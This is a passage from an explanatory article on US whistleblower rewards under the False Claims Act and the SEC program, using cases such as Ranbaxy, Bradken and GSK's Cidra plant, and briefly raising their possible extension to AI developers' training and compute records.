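# Paying Whistleblowers to Expose False Regulatory Records: The False Claims Act, the SEC Program and AI Training and Compute Records

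## What is a whistleblower bounty, and why pay for news of a false record?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing, usually by the organisation they work for. A whistleblower bounty, also called a reward or award, is a payment to that person when their information leads to a penalty or recovery. It is usually a share of the money collected. The United States has two well-established federal bounty programs. Under the False Claims Act, private people can sue companies that cheat the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices US financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case.

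Such payments interest regulators because regulators depend on records that companies write about themselves. Drug makers report their own test results, foundries certify their own steel, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to document how they train their models and how much computing power they use. When one of these records is false, the people who know it usually work for the company.

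Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) annual reports in 2006 and 2007 that gave dates for its stability tests. Laboratories use these tests to detect impurities and to work out how a drug should be stored, and they must repeat them at fixed intervals to see how the product changes over time. Some of Ranbaxy's dates were false. According to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, the company admitted that it had run some tests weeks or months later than it reported, and others on the same day or within days of each other when the rules required gaps of months. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) gives three, six and nine months as examples of the required intervals. The government did not allege that the drugs had harmed anyone.

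A false report of this sort looks like an honest one. An FDA reviewer would see a series of results with properly spaced dates. To detect the falsehood, the reviewer would have needed the laboratory's own records or an account from somebody who had been there. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, told the government what he knew, and IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* put his share of the money at about $48.6 million.

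### Reports, retained records and statements to investors

A false regulatory record is a report, log, certificate or data file that a regulator relies on and that its maker knows to be untrue. The knowledge is part of the definition, and it can be the harder part to establish. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, had to score its own compliance with a set of cybersecurity controls, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it filed a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true figure was −142. As the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* recounts, MORSECORP left the old score in the Defense Department's system until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. For those eleven months the score was plainly a false record. Whether it was one from the start depends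 on what people at the company believed in January 2021, and the facts that MORSECORP admitted do not settle that. (The Defense Department was a customer here rather than a regulator, but it set the rule and relied on the company's account of its own compliance, which is what matters for present purposes.)

MORSECORP's score and Ranbaxy's annual reports are both records that a company sends to an authority. The authority holds a copy, so nobody can later dispute what the company said or when, but the authority has nothing to compare that copy with.

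Companies also keep records on their own premises for inspectors to read. GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* lists incomplete testing records among the problems at Ranbaxy's two plants. An incomplete record is much easier to catch than a false one, because an inspector can see the gap. If someone fills the gap with an invented number before the visit, the company has committed fraud, but its records look better to the inspector.

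Statements to investors are different again, because a company makes them to people deciding what to do with their money, and the regulator acts on those people's behalf. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a group of employees who together exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project and received more than $4.5 million.

Some false data falls outside all these categories. Toyobo was the only manufacturer of Zylon, a fibre used in bulletproof vests. The Justice Department's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims* describes the government's allegation that Toyobo knew the fibre degraded quickly in ordinary heat and humidity, and published data that understated the problem. Published product data is neither a filing nor a statement to investors, but the False Claims Act could apply because the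 United States had bought the vests.

### Why a consistent lie passes inspection

A falsified record can go undetected for decades. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, owned by Bradken, the US Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings for submarines. For some three decades, she altered test results to hide that batches of steel had failed the Navy's standards for strength and toughness. The false results covered more than 240 batches, about half of the castings the foundry had produced for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The government alleged that Bradken's internal controls were inadequate to identify hundreds of false results, according to the Justice Department's *Bradken Inc. Pays $10.8 Million to Resolve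 False Claims Act Allegations*.

A forger who knows the specification can invent figures that meet it, so a false certificate can pass a check that every field is filled in, the figures meet the specification and the dates run in order. Suppose an inspector believes that one certificate in twenty is false. If false certificates pass the check as reliably as true ones, the inspector should still expect one in twenty of those that pass to be false. This kind of check catches mistakes and careless forgeries. To catch a careful forgery, the inspector needs evidence that the forger did not control, such as a second set of records, a fresh test of the steel or a witness.

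The Bradken case began in May 2017, when a laboratory employee found altered test cards and other discrepancies in the company's records. HeraldNet's news report *Feds* identifies this person as a metallurgist the company was grooming to replace Thomas. Investigators then compared internal company records with the results Thomas had certified and found hundreds of false entries. The contradicting evidence had existed inside the company for years, but nobody had compared the two sets of figures because nobody had a reason to until a newcomer with the right training looked at the cards.

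Bradken's response bears on whether it is enough for an insider to tell the boss. The company disclosed the employee's findings to the Navy, but then misleadingly suggested that the discrepancies were not the result of fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company later admitted that its misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. The Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the risk to its submarines, more than the $10.8 million Bradken paid to settle.

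Broader evidence, about tips in general rather than paid ones, suggests that people find frauds that document checks miss. In its comment on the SEC's proposed rules for its new program, the watchdog group POGO (2010) cited a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which a tip or complaint had uncovered nearly half of occupational fraud cases. It also cited a study in which whistleblowers had played a bigger part in detecting fraud than external auditors, government regulators or the media. POGO was arguing for a stronger award program, and the tips in the survey came from customers and vendors as well as employees. More importantly, the survey covered only detected frauds, so it cannot show how many went undetected, and it would leave out false records kept well enough to escape notice.

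### Two ways to pay for inside knowledge

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, during the Civil War, because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. Its central device is the *qui tam* suit (from a Latin phrase for someone who sues on the king's behalf as well as their own). A private person, called the relator, sues a company in the government's name for a share of any recovery. The government may intervene, or take over the case; if it declines, the relator may continue alone. Congress increased the incentives for relators in 1986, and the Act's modern history dates from then. Defendants who lose owe three times the government's damages, plus penalties, and the relator typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

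The SEC program is much younger. It came out of the 2008 financial crisis and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fund, a Ponzi scheme that the SEC had failed to detect. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose warnings about Madoff the agency had ignored for years, recommended to Congress that the government pay people in the industry who reported fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act, signed in July 2010, created a similar program. Under it, an insider submits a tip, a report of a possible violation, instead of suing, and the agency decides what to do with it.

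| | False Claims Act suit | SEC program |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider does | Files a suit in the government's name | Sends a tip to the agency |
| Who controls the case | The government if it intervenes, otherwise the relator | The SEC |
| What triggers payment | A settlement or judgment that recovers money for the government | An SEC action with sanctions above $1 million, once the SEC collects |
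| Share | Typically 15% to 30% of the recovery | 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected |
| Who pays | The defendant, out of the recovery | A fund that violators' penalties finance |

In both designs the money ultimately comes from the wrongdoer, so taxpayers don't have to buy information that may turn out to be worthless. The insider bears the risk that there will be nothing to share. The SEC's report for 2025 describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to its staff, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and saved them significant time. The SEC had collected nothing from the violators when it issued its final order, so it paid the whistleblower nothing.

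The difference in control matters most when officials are slow or unpersuaded. A relator can still pursue a case in court after the government declines it, but a person who sends a tip to the SEC has no such option. This limit is a little odd in a program with roots in the Madoff affair, because Markopolos had information and willingly gave it to the SEC, which did not act on it. A bounty does not solve that problem unless it also changes how the agency handles tips.

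Private control has also drawn a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal district court in Florida held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, reasoning in effect that relators exercise the power of government officers without being properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated that decision on September 1, 2026. As Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains, the judges held that relators are not officers because they do not occupy a continuing position established by law. The suits therefore continue for now, but Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that the case has gone back to the district court for arguments under the Constitution's Vesting and Take Care clauses. Both clauses concern the president's authority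 over the execution of the laws.

Neither the False Claims Act nor the SEC program pays whistleblowers merely for exposing a false record. A False Claims Act case requires money that somebody wrongly took or kept from the government, and an SEC case requires a violation of securities law. If a company files a dishonest safety report with an agency that pays it nothing, and misleads no investor by doing so, an employee who exposes the report can expect no bounty from either program.

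### Reward and protection

Many whistleblower laws forbid retaliation but offer no money beyond compensation for harm. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm done to someone because they reported. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for instance, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. An employee who loses a job for reporting can seek reinstatement and back pay, but gets no share of any penalty. Dodd-Frank both forbids retaliation and pays a bounty. *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program*, a legal commentary, calls the Act's anti-retaliation provisions "typical" and treats the bounty as more notable.

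Protection offsets what an insider loses by reporting, and a reward adds a possible gain. Suppose an engineer expects that reporting a false record will cost her $300,000 in lost earnings (an invented figure). A perfect protection law would restore all of it, leaving her as well off as if she had kept quiet. If she had no protection but a one-in-ten chance of an award of $851,000, the amount the MORSECORP whistleblower received, that chance would be worth about $85,000 on average, and she would still expect to lose some $215,000. She comes out ahead only if she has both. This calculation leaves out conscience, anger and loyalty to colleagues, any of which may matter more to her than the money. Real protection is also well short of perfect. The SEC's 2025 report mentions joint whistleblowers who shared approximately $12 million, some of whom had suffered hardships because they reported, even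 though the statute prohibits retaliation.

The big awards do not prove that money draws such people out. Thakur received $48.6 million, but FDA inspectors also documented manufacturing violations themselves at Ranbaxy's plants in 2006 and 2008, and the size of a payment is not evidence of whether the person would have stayed silent without it. The Bradken employee raised the alarm inside the company, and the Justice Department's accounts of the case mention no bounty. The question about these programs, and about any attempt to extend them to AI developers' records, is therefore under what conditions money brings out knowledge of a false record that would otherwise have stayed inside the company.

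## How does a False Claims Act suit turn inside knowledge into money?

An insider who wants a reward under the False Claims Act must sue the company on behalf of the United States, following the procedure in 31 U.S.C. § 3730. The insider, called the relator, files a complaint, which the court keeps under seal so that the company does not learn of it. The relator also gives the government a copy and a written disclosure of substantially all the important evidence they hold. Someone in a testing laboratory might disclose altered test cards, the names of the people who altered them and an explanation of how to read the figures.

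The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it if the government shows good cause. Investigators use the time to check the allegations. The relator can drop the suit only if the court and the Attorney General both consent.

The government then decides whether to intervene. If it does, it runs the case and can settle over the relator's objection as long as a judge finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable. If it declines, the relator's own lawyers must gather evidence from the company, answer its motions and either negotiate a settlement or go to trial.

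Even after declining to join a suit, the government can intervene later and ask a judge to dismiss it. Judge Don Willett (2026) described such a case, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported her concerns about the sites to her supervisors and then to the FDA, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. She sued in January 2021 and later alleged that Pfizer had sent the FDA fabricated or manipulated data. The government declined to intervene, and she continued alone. It later intervened and asked the trial judge to dismiss her fraud claims, arguing that they lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with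 demands for evidence. The judge agreed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, so the allegations about the data never went to trial.

A successful relator receives a share of the proceeds, and the defendant pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. Elaine Thomas, who altered the steel test results at Bradken, knew more about them than anyone else, but after her conviction she could not have collected a reward for reporting the fraud.

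### What the relator has to prove

The Act protects public money, so a case needs a claim on that money. A claim can be a bill sent to a federal agency or to a program that spends federal funds. The Act also covers people who make or use a false record to support a false claim, which matters because a false regulatory record is not usually a claim itself. Bradken's certificates are an example because they accompanied castings built for the Navy.

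A company can also violate the Act by hiding money it owes the government. The Justice Department notes that the government uses the Act against importers who try to avoid customs duties by misstating what their goods are or where they come from. The definitions in *31 U.S.C. §§ 3729-3733* also cover obligations to pay that arise from a statute, a regulation or a fee-based relationship, but exclude records made under the tax code.

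The claim must also be false or fraudulent. The leading case on what that means is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). According to the complaint, a teenager named Yarushka Rivera received counselling at a Massachusetts clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services, and she died of a seizure in 2009. A counsellor at the clinic then told her mother and stepfather that few employees there held licences. Only one of the five people who had treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance program for poor and disabled people, using codes for particular types of therapy and identification numbers for particular jobs.

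None of those bills contained a statement about licences. The company argued that a business does not promise it has followed every underlying rule just by requesting payment. The Court rejected that argument 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar*. A bill that describes a specific service can be fraudulent if it leaves out a violation that makes the description misleading. This widens the range of knowledge an insider can use, since a record can be accurate in every line and still support a fraudulent claim.

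Under the Act, knowledge includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, so a relator does not need an email in which a manager admits to lying. For example, if MORSECORP had made no serious attempt to check its first cybersecurity score of 104 before filing it, the filing might have been reckless even if everyone there believed the number.

### When does a false record matter enough?

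A false statement is material if it could influence the decision of the person relying on it, which in a False Claims Act case is the decision whether to pay. The statute words this loosely, requiring only that the statement have a natural tendency to influence payment or be capable of influencing it. In *Escobar*, however, the Supreme Court called the materiality requirement "demanding" and told judges to look at how the government would really have behaved.

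If an agency has declared a rule to be a condition of payment, that is evidence that the rule is material, but a violation may still be too minor to matter. It is also not enough that the government could have refused to pay had it known of the violation. A rule can be material even if nobody wrote it down as a condition. A foundry that invents a toughness result for steel that failed the test has probably committed a material falsehood, because toughness matters more than almost anything else to a buyer of submarine parts. Recording the wrong date on a certificate for sound steel is probably not material.

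The Court added that if the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing of the violation, this is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. The rule is sensible where officials don't mind the violation, but it works less well where they do mind and cannot do without the product. A navy with one leading supplier of castings may keep buying from it after discovering a fraud, and the supplier's lawyers can then cite the payments. An insider who warns an agency informally faces a similar difficulty if officials do nothing and keep paying. Because the evidence is not conclusive, a relator can still explain why the payments continued, but the relator is in a stronger position if no explanation is needed.

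### Who may sue, and with how much detail

Once someone has filed a suit, nobody except the government may bring a related one based on the same facts. Under this first-to-file rule, if ten technicians know about a falsified test, the first to sue can shut out the other nine. Because the first complaint is under seal, the others may not know they are too late. The rule discourages people from waiting for a fraud and the eventual recovery to grow, and it spares the government from paying repeatedly for the same facts.

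A relator needs to file before anyone else does, but also needs enough detail to plead fraud. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who alleges fraud to describe its circumstances with particularity, which in practice means who did what, when, where and how. All three companies in Jackson's case used this rule in their first motions to dismiss, and the judge granted those motions but later allowed her to amend her complaint. The rule protects companies from suits based on rumour, but it can be hard for technical staff to meet. Under the False Claims Act, the fraud has to connect to a claim for payment, and a metallurgist who has every altered test card may never have seen an invoice.

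A public-disclosure bar also prevents people from collecting rewards for repeating what the government or the press has already published. Unless the government objects, a court must dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have appeared in the news media, in a federal report, audit or investigation, or in a federal hearing in which the government was a party. The bar does not apply to an "original source", meaning a relator who told the government before the public disclosure, or who has independent knowledge that materially adds to it and gave the government that knowledge before suing. An engineer who talks to a journalist before telling the government can lose the right to sue if she has nothing substantial to add to the published story.

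Companies invoke the public-disclosure bar even when the alleged falsehood is in a regulatory filing. In July 2026 four drug makers asked a California court to dismiss a suit accusing them of filing false ceiling prices for a federal discount program, arguing that the bar ruled it out, according to Law360's *Big Pharma Cos. Want 340B Drug Price FCA Suit Tossed*. The bar is more likely to block an outsider who works from published figures than an employee with unpublished laboratory notebooks, which suits a law meant to pay for inside knowledge.

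### What a $50 million loss would pay

Suppose a company's false record causes the government to lose $50 million. The Act triples the damages to $150 million and adds a penalty of up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, for each false claim. If the record supported 1,000 invoices, the penalties could add another $10 million. Excluding penalties, the relator's share would be as follows.

| Outcome | Relator's share | Payment from $150 million |
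|---|---|---|
| The government intervenes | 15% to 25% | $22.5 million to $37.5 million |
| The government declines and the relator wins | 25% to 30% | $37.5 million to $45 million |
| The government intervenes, but the case rests mainly on public disclosures from other people | At most 10% | At most $15 million |

When the government intervenes, the relator's share within the ordinary range depends on how much they contributed to the prosecution. The range is higher when the government declines, to compensate for the extra work and risk. At the middle of each range, a relator would receive $30 million with the government's help and $41.25 million without it. Going alone would therefore pay better on average only if the relator's chance of winning was at least 73% of the chance with the government in charge, even before counting the cost of a long lawsuit.

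These figures assume that a court orders the full amount and the company pays it. A company that settles normally expects to pay less than it would after losing a trial. If the company in the example settled for $100 million, a relator in an intervened case would receive between $15 million and $25 million.

### How much money the suits recover

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, settlements and judgments under the Act came to $6.89 billion, the highest annual total ever. Qui tam suits accounted for $5.34 billion of this, or 77.5%, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. Of the qui tam total, $3.05 billion came from cases the government had intervened in or otherwise pursued, and $2.29 billion came from cases it had declined. The percentages below are calculated from the same tables.

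| Fiscal year | All settlements and judgments | From qui tam suits | Qui tam share | Qui tam cases the government declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.71 billion | $1.69 billion | 29.7% | $0.48 billion |
| 2022 | $2.26 billion | $2.01 billion | 88.9% | $1.20 billion |
| 2023 | $2.90 billion | $2.53 billion | 87.3% | $0.50 billion |
| 2024 | $3.13 billion | $2.63 billion | 83.9% | $0.31 billion |
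| 2025 | $6.89 billion | $5.34 billion | 77.5% | $2.29 billion |
| All years since October 1986 | $85.65 billion | $60.97 billion | 71.2% | $7.86 billion |

The annual share varies widely because a few very large cases can dominate a year. In 2021 it fell below 30%, mainly because health cases that the government started itself brought in $3.6 billion. The long-run figure of 71% is a better guide to how much of the money comes from cases that private people bring, but it does not measure how many of those frauds the government would have found on its own.

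TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that the record 2025 total includes judgments under appeal on which the government has not yet collected anything. TAF Coalition supports whistleblowers, so it has no obvious motive to play down the figures. Its main example is a $1.6 billion judgment that relators won at trial, without the government, against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson. Without that judgment, the year's total would be about $5.3 billion, below the totals for 2014 and 2021, and the qui tam share would be about 71%.

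Recoveries in declined cases would shrink most, from $2.29 billion to about $0.7 billion. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* calls the larger figure "impressive" and treats it as support for letting relators continue alone. But before 2025, declined cases produced only about 10% of qui tam money. This low share means that the government's decision to intervene has usually mattered a lot to how much a suit brings in. It does not prove that relators litigate badly, because the government presumably takes the stronger cases.

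Payments to relators also suggest that much of the money awarded remains uncollected. Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* puts these payments at about $330 million, down 31% from 2024. That is 6% of the year's qui tam recoveries, although the statutory minimum is normally 15%. The share is low partly because relators are paid from money collected rather than money awarded. They received $44 million in cases the government declined to join, where the minimum share is 25%, which implies collections of no more than about $177 million. This is a rough estimate because payments can relate to an earlier year's judgment.

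Since 1986, relators have received about 16% of recoveries in cases where the government intervened. That is near the bottom of the legal range, and at that rate the relator in the $50 million example would get about $24 million. The true average share is probably somewhat higher, because the recoveries include money that relators had not yet been paid on and parts of settlements unrelated to their claims.

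Relators filed 1,297 new suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, while the government opened 401 matters of its own. The number of new suits was nearly double the average for 2010 to 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026). In fiscal 1987, the first year after Congress strengthened the Act, relators filed only 31 qui tam suits, which recovered nothing. Private suits did not outnumber the government's own matters until 1995. Because cases take years, the 2025 recoveries are a poor measure of the quality of the suits filed that year. Health care supplied more than $5.7 billion of those recoveries but only 38% of the new matters, so future recoveries may come from a wider range of industries.

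### The constitutional challenge

Companies that challenge the qui tam provisions rely on three clauses in Article II of the Constitution. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, the Take Care Clause requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint its officers.

The 2024 ruling against the provisions came in a case that Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, brought in Florida in 2019. She alleged that her employer and related companies had sent false diagnosis codes to Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, to obtain higher payments. The government declined to intervene. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle reasoned that a relator is an officer of the United States because the role carries significant authority and is a continuing position. The U.S. District Court for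 the Middle District of Florida's *Judgment in a Civil Case* (2024) dismissed the suit on September 30, 2024. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov, Holding That FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Are Constitutional*, Mizelle's court was the first federal court to dismiss a False Claims Act case on this ground.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision after examining only whether a relator holds a continuing position. Morgan Lewis explains that the judges considered whether a relator's tenure is permanent, how long the duties last, whether the pay continues and whether the duties are personal. They found that a relator's role ends with the case, that the reward is a single payment made only if the case succeeds, and that no second relator can take over the job. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority.

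The district court must now consider the Vesting and Take Care arguments, which object that a private person with a financial stake decides whom to sue in the government's name, and that the president can neither choose nor dismiss that person. These arguments apply whether or not a relator is an officer. In the Eleventh Circuit the defendants called relators "self-appointed, unaccountable bounty hunters", according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, earlier courts rejected the Take Care argument because the government keeps enough control over the suits. The Fifth Circuit's ruling against Jackson supports that reasoning, since it confirms that officials can stop a suit they had previously declined to join. But it also makes relators less independent, and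 their independence is much of what distinguishes a qui tam suit from a tip.

Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in whether the qui tam provisions violate Article II of the Constitution. In *Polansky*, a 2023 case, Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" that they do, and Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the issue deserved attention. The Court needs four votes to take a case, and in May 2026 it declined to hear one involving Eli Lilly.

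Two pending appeals could bring the issue back. One is Janssen's appeal to the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, in a suit that relators filed in 2012. Dinsmore reports that Janssen raised all three clauses. The court heard argument in March 2026 and then sent the parties to mediation, so a settlement could leave the constitutional question undecided there.

In the Fifth Circuit, a Texas medical practice is appealing a jury verdict that it billed Medicare fraudulently. The full court upheld the qui tam provisions in 2001 against challenges under the Appointments and Take Care Clauses, but two of its judges have recently questioned that decision. If the panel considers itself bound by the 2001 ruling, the practice wants the full court to reconsider it. The Justice Department has intervened to defend the provisions. As of September 2026, the court had not decided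 whether to hear oral argument.

A ruling against all qui tam suits would end the type of suit that produces most of the Act's recoveries, although the government could still bring cases itself. A narrower ruling might affect only the suits that the government declines to join. Neither ruling would necessarily stop Congress from paying people for information while letting officials decide whether to sue, as the SEC program does.

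## What have pharmaceutical suits uncovered, and how often was a record falsified?

Drug companies paid the US government at least $18.1 billion under the False Claims Act between 1991 and 2021, more than three times what defence contractors paid. The industry is therefore a good place to see what kinds of wrongdoing the Act's system of rewards exposes. Some suits revealed false test data, but far more concerned how companies promoted their drugs, whom they paid to prescribe them and what prices they reported.

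The best count comes from *Thirty-One Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (Abrams and Wolfe, 2024), published by the consumer group Public Citizen. Abrams and Wolfe searched federal and state press releases and found 482 settlements and judgments against drug manufacturers from 1991 to 2021, worth $62.3 billion, which they sorted by type of violation. The count includes criminal penalties and cases that began without a whistleblower. For the years before mid-2012, it leaves out settlements and judgments below $1 million.

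| Type of violation | What the company allegedly did | Settlements citing it | Penalties for it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharging government health programs | Inflated its reported prices, withheld its lowest price or failed to pay rebates | 210 | $6.9 billion |
| Unlawful promotion | Marketed drugs for unapproved uses or played down their risks | 141 | $22.3 billion |
| Kickbacks | Paid doctors and others to influence prescribing | 95 | $4.7 billion |
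| Monopoly practices | Colluded with rivals or unlawfully prolonged a patent monopoly | 38 | $2.6 billion |
| Concealing data | Hid study results, or sent false data to the federal government | 18 | $0.3 billion |
| Poor manufacturing | Sold drugs that failed FDA standards | 12 | $1.8 billion |
| All other types | Mainly environmental, financial and distribution offences | 31 | $4.0 billion |
| Several types, with no way to divide the money | | | $20.2 billion |

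Some settlements cite more than one violation, so the counts add up to 545. The categories describe allegations more often than proven facts, because companies that settle rarely admit guilt.

Concealed or falsified data appear in fewer than 4% of the settlements and account for about 0.5% of the money. The 0.5% figure is too low. Three of the twenty largest settlements (GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion in 2012, Johnson & Johnson's $2 billion in 2013 and Abbott's $1.5 billion in 2012) involved concealed data as well as unlawful promotion and kickbacks. Adding all three would raise the share above 10%, but it would also include money that the companies paid over their marketing. Ranbaxy's $500 million settlement exceeds the total for the data category, so at least part of it must be counted elsewhere in the table, presumably under manufacturing.

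Concealing data is also different from falsifying it. A company that hides an unfavourable trial is withholding a true record. Abrams and Wolfe do not say how many of the 18 settlements involved invented or altered figures.

The share of settlements that involved a falsified record depends heavily on whether reported prices count as records, and they probably should. A drug maker tells Medicaid what it charges, and the program uses that figure to calculate what it owes or is owed. If the company knows the figure is wrong, it has made a false regulatory record. Some of the 210 overcharging cases involved no false report, since a company can report its prices honestly and still fail to pay a rebate. Falsified records therefore feature in anywhere from a few per cent of the settlements to nearly half, depending on how many of the overcharging cases involved false prices. Most of the false records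 these cases exposed were probably figures used directly to calculate a payment.

Price cases peaked at 41 in 2013 and have since fallen to five or fewer a year. Abrams and Wolfe think one likely reason is that Medicaid programs stopped basing drug payments on "average wholesale prices", which companies often inflated, and began using what pharmacies had actually paid. If so, the government reduced this fraud by no longer relying on the false prices, which is cheaper than paying people to expose them.

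Whistleblower suits triggered at least some of the investigation in 112 of 214 federal settlements. Those 112 settlements brought in $29.3 billion of the $49.5 billion total, or 59%. Without the $8.3 billion opioid settlement with Purdue Pharma in 2020, which no whistleblower suit prompted, the share would be 71%. Both percentages include the full value of each settlement, even if the whistleblower exposed only part of the wrongdoing.

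### Ranbaxy and Cidra: paying for bad drugs

Dinesh Thakur was Ranbaxy's director of research information and project management, so his job dealt with the company's data rather than its production lines. He first took the problem to his employer. In a statement carried by the Associated Press, he said the company's failure to act "left me with no choice but to alert healthcare authorities". He filed his suit in 2007, according to the case number in *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*. The court unsealed it in May 2013, when Ranbaxy pleaded guilty.

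In the years between, the FDA acted on its own authority. According to Business Standard, it barred about 30 Ranbaxy drugs from the US market in 2008 and accused the company in 2009 of falsifying data and test results in drug applications. Thakur's lawyer said Thakur was the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions. The lawyer had an interest in making that claim, but if it is true, the FDA's inspections are weaker evidence that it would have caught Ranbaxy without an insider, because inspectors find more when somebody has told them where to look.

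Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts. Four were for false statements to the FDA, which covered the invented test dates. According to Skadden (2013), the company paid $150 million in the criminal case and another $350 million in the civil settlement. The federal government received $231.8 million of the settlement and the states received $118.2 million. Thakur received $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal share.

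The civil settlement concerned the quality of Ranbaxy's drugs rather than the false dates. The government contended that drugs from two Indian plants had not met their specifications and that Ranbaxy had therefore caused false claims to reach Medicaid, Medicare and other federal programs between 2003 and 2010. The Chanler Group's *Ranbaxy Settles False Claims Allegations for $500M; Whistleblower to Get $48.6M* notes that tests at the wrong intervals gave unreliable results about shelf life, so the false dates were related to the civil claims. But the government punished the false statements to the regulator as a crime, and Thakur's award came from the civil settlement over substandard drugs.

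Cheryl Eckard's case involved even fewer falsified records. She was a quality assurance manager at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company with a plant at Cidra, Puerto Rico. According to Fierce Pharma, she says she warned the company about problems at the plant and it fired her instead of fixing them. She sued in 2004 (JURIST, *GlaxoSmithKline settles false-claim lawsuit for $750 million*, 2010).

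The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* describes manufacturing failures at the Cidra plant between 2001 and 2005. The plant failed to keep microorganisms out of an anti-nausea drug and a skin ointment. Its two-layer antidepressant tablets could split, leaving patients with a half that had no active ingredient or a half without the slow-release layer. The company called the splitting a "critical defect". Some diabetes tablets may have held too much or too little of the active ingredient, and tablets of different drugs or strengths ended up in the same bottle.

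According to Getnick & Getnick's *Pharmaceuticals*, an account by Eckard's lawyers, the FDA seized all stocks of two of the drugs and put the plant under outside supervision, and GSK later closed it. In 2010 a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty and pay $150 million, and GSK agreed to pay $600 million to settle the civil claims. Eckard received about $96 million, or 22% of the federal government's $436 million share of the civil settlement. Her lawyers call it the largest reward any single US whistleblower had received by then.

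In its announcement, the Justice Department did not accuse anyone at Cidra of forging a test result. It alleged that public programs bought batches of drugs that fell materially short of the strength and purity GSK had promised the FDA. Eckard needed only to compare what the company had promised with what it produced. A forged certificate would have helped prove that GSK knew about the defects, but the government could make its case without one.

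Both insiders waited about six years between filing suit and being paid, and both had the government on their side.

### Lilly's reported prices

*Streck v. Eli Lilly* took twice as long, and the relator, Ronald Streck, litigated the case without the government. He had run a network of drug wholesalers, the kind of business that signs the contracts at issue, and was not a Lilly employee. He sued Lilly and several other manufacturers in 2014.

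The suit concerned the average manufacturer price, which each company calculates from its own sales and reports to Medicaid. For most brand-name drugs, the company must pay Medicaid a rebate that depends on this price, and a lower reported price means a smaller rebate. The rules let a company leave certain genuine service fees out of the calculation, such as a fair payment to a wholesaler for storing and distributing its drugs.

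Goodwin's *Supreme Court Declines to Review $220 Million Drug Pricing Judgment* (2026) explains how Lilly used that exclusion. Suppose a wholesaler buys a drug from Lilly for $100, and Lilly raises its price to $110 while the drug is still in the warehouse. The wholesaler now charges a pharmacy the higher price. Under Lilly's contracts, the wholesaler owed the extra $10 to Lilly, which collected it by deducting it from the service fee it owed the wholesaler. Lilly had in effect sold the drug for $110, but it treated the $10 as part of the service fee and left it out of its reported price. If the rebate were 20% of that price, Medicaid would get $20 instead of $22. (These prices and the 20% are invented to show the mechanism.)

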